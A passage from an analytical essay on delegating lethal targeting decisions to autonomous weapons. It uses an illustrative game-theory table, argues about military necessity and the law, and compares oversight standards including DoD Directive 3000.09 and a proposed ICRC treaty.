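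Many uncrewed weapons have a human operator, so the command's name does not mean that its machines will have final authority to kill. According to the memo, the command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange," which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. These competitive aims could lead a state to delegate decisions even if its machines made more mistakes than people.

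Suppose two countries, A and B, are at war. Each can have people approve its attacks or let machines decide. The machines are faster but less accurate, so letting them decide raises the number of civilians a country wrongly kills from 200 to 300.

| | B keeps people in charge | B lets machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | Each loses 1,000 soldiers; 400 civilians die | A loses 2,000 soldiers and B loses 600; 500 civilians die |
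| A lets machines decide | A loses 600 soldiers and B loses 2,000; 500 civilians die | Each loses 1,200 soldiers; 600 civilians die |

Whatever B does, A loses fewer soldiers by delegating. The same is true of B, so both are likely to delegate. Each then loses 200 more soldiers than if neither had delegated, and 200 more civilians die. This reasoning does not depend on the machines being accurate. It is an argument from necessity, like Hammes's, and even a sound version would not support the claim that machines make fewer errors.

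A state that waits may lose crews, and perhaps the war, if its opponent's drones can find and attack a gun crew in seconds while its own need an officer's approval. But the numbers in the table are invented, and speed is worth less if the opponent's drones waste their ammunition on decoys or hit their own side. An officer who needs ten seconds for each approval can approve six attacks a minute, so a state could keep up with 60 a minute with ten officers, as long as their radio links worked and ten seconds were enough.

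The state can also automate its defenses first. Letting a machine shoot down incoming drones reduces the opponent's speed advantage without giving the machine authority to choose people as targets. The ICRC's proposal would allow this where no civilians are present. Necessity is a much weaker reason for letting a machine choose which suspects to bomb in their homes, because an army usually has hours or days to decide that.

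The law also limits what necessity can justify. States already took military needs into account when they wrote the rules on distinction and proportionality, so an army cannot excuse an attack on civilians by saying that its opponent was faster. Both countries in the example would be better off if neither delegated, so the argument also supports seeking an agreement. But neither could easily tell from the outside whether the other's drones wait for a person's approval.

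### Comparing the standards

The standards differ as much in who checks the weapon as in what they measure.

| Standard | What it measures | Could fewer errors satisfy it? | Who verifies it | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings's certification | Whether the weapon outperforms people in similar circumstances | Yes | The maker and the military, under international standards nobody has written yet | The maker could be liable |
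| Legal review | Whether the weapon can obey the law in its expected use | Partly | The state that wants the weapon | A new review if the weapon changes |
| Anthropic's condition | Reliability and guardrails | Yes, if the guardrails also exist | Anthropic | Not specified |
| Directive 3000.09 | Test results, and whether the design allows "appropriate" human judgment | Largely | Pentagon officials | Left mainly to the Pentagon |
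| The ICRC's proposed treaty | Predictability, type of target, place of use and human supervision | Not for weapons aimed at people | Depends on the treaty | A state that broke the treaty would be responsible |

In the first four rows, an organization that wants to sell or use the weapon also helps decide whether it is good enough. Airlines and drug companies also have an interest in their own test results, but outside regulators can ground a plane or withdraw a medicine. If the commander's system performed well enough, it might pass all four checks without anyone outside the military and its suppliers seeing the results. Under the ICRC's treaty, the commander could not let it choose whom to kill, however good the results.
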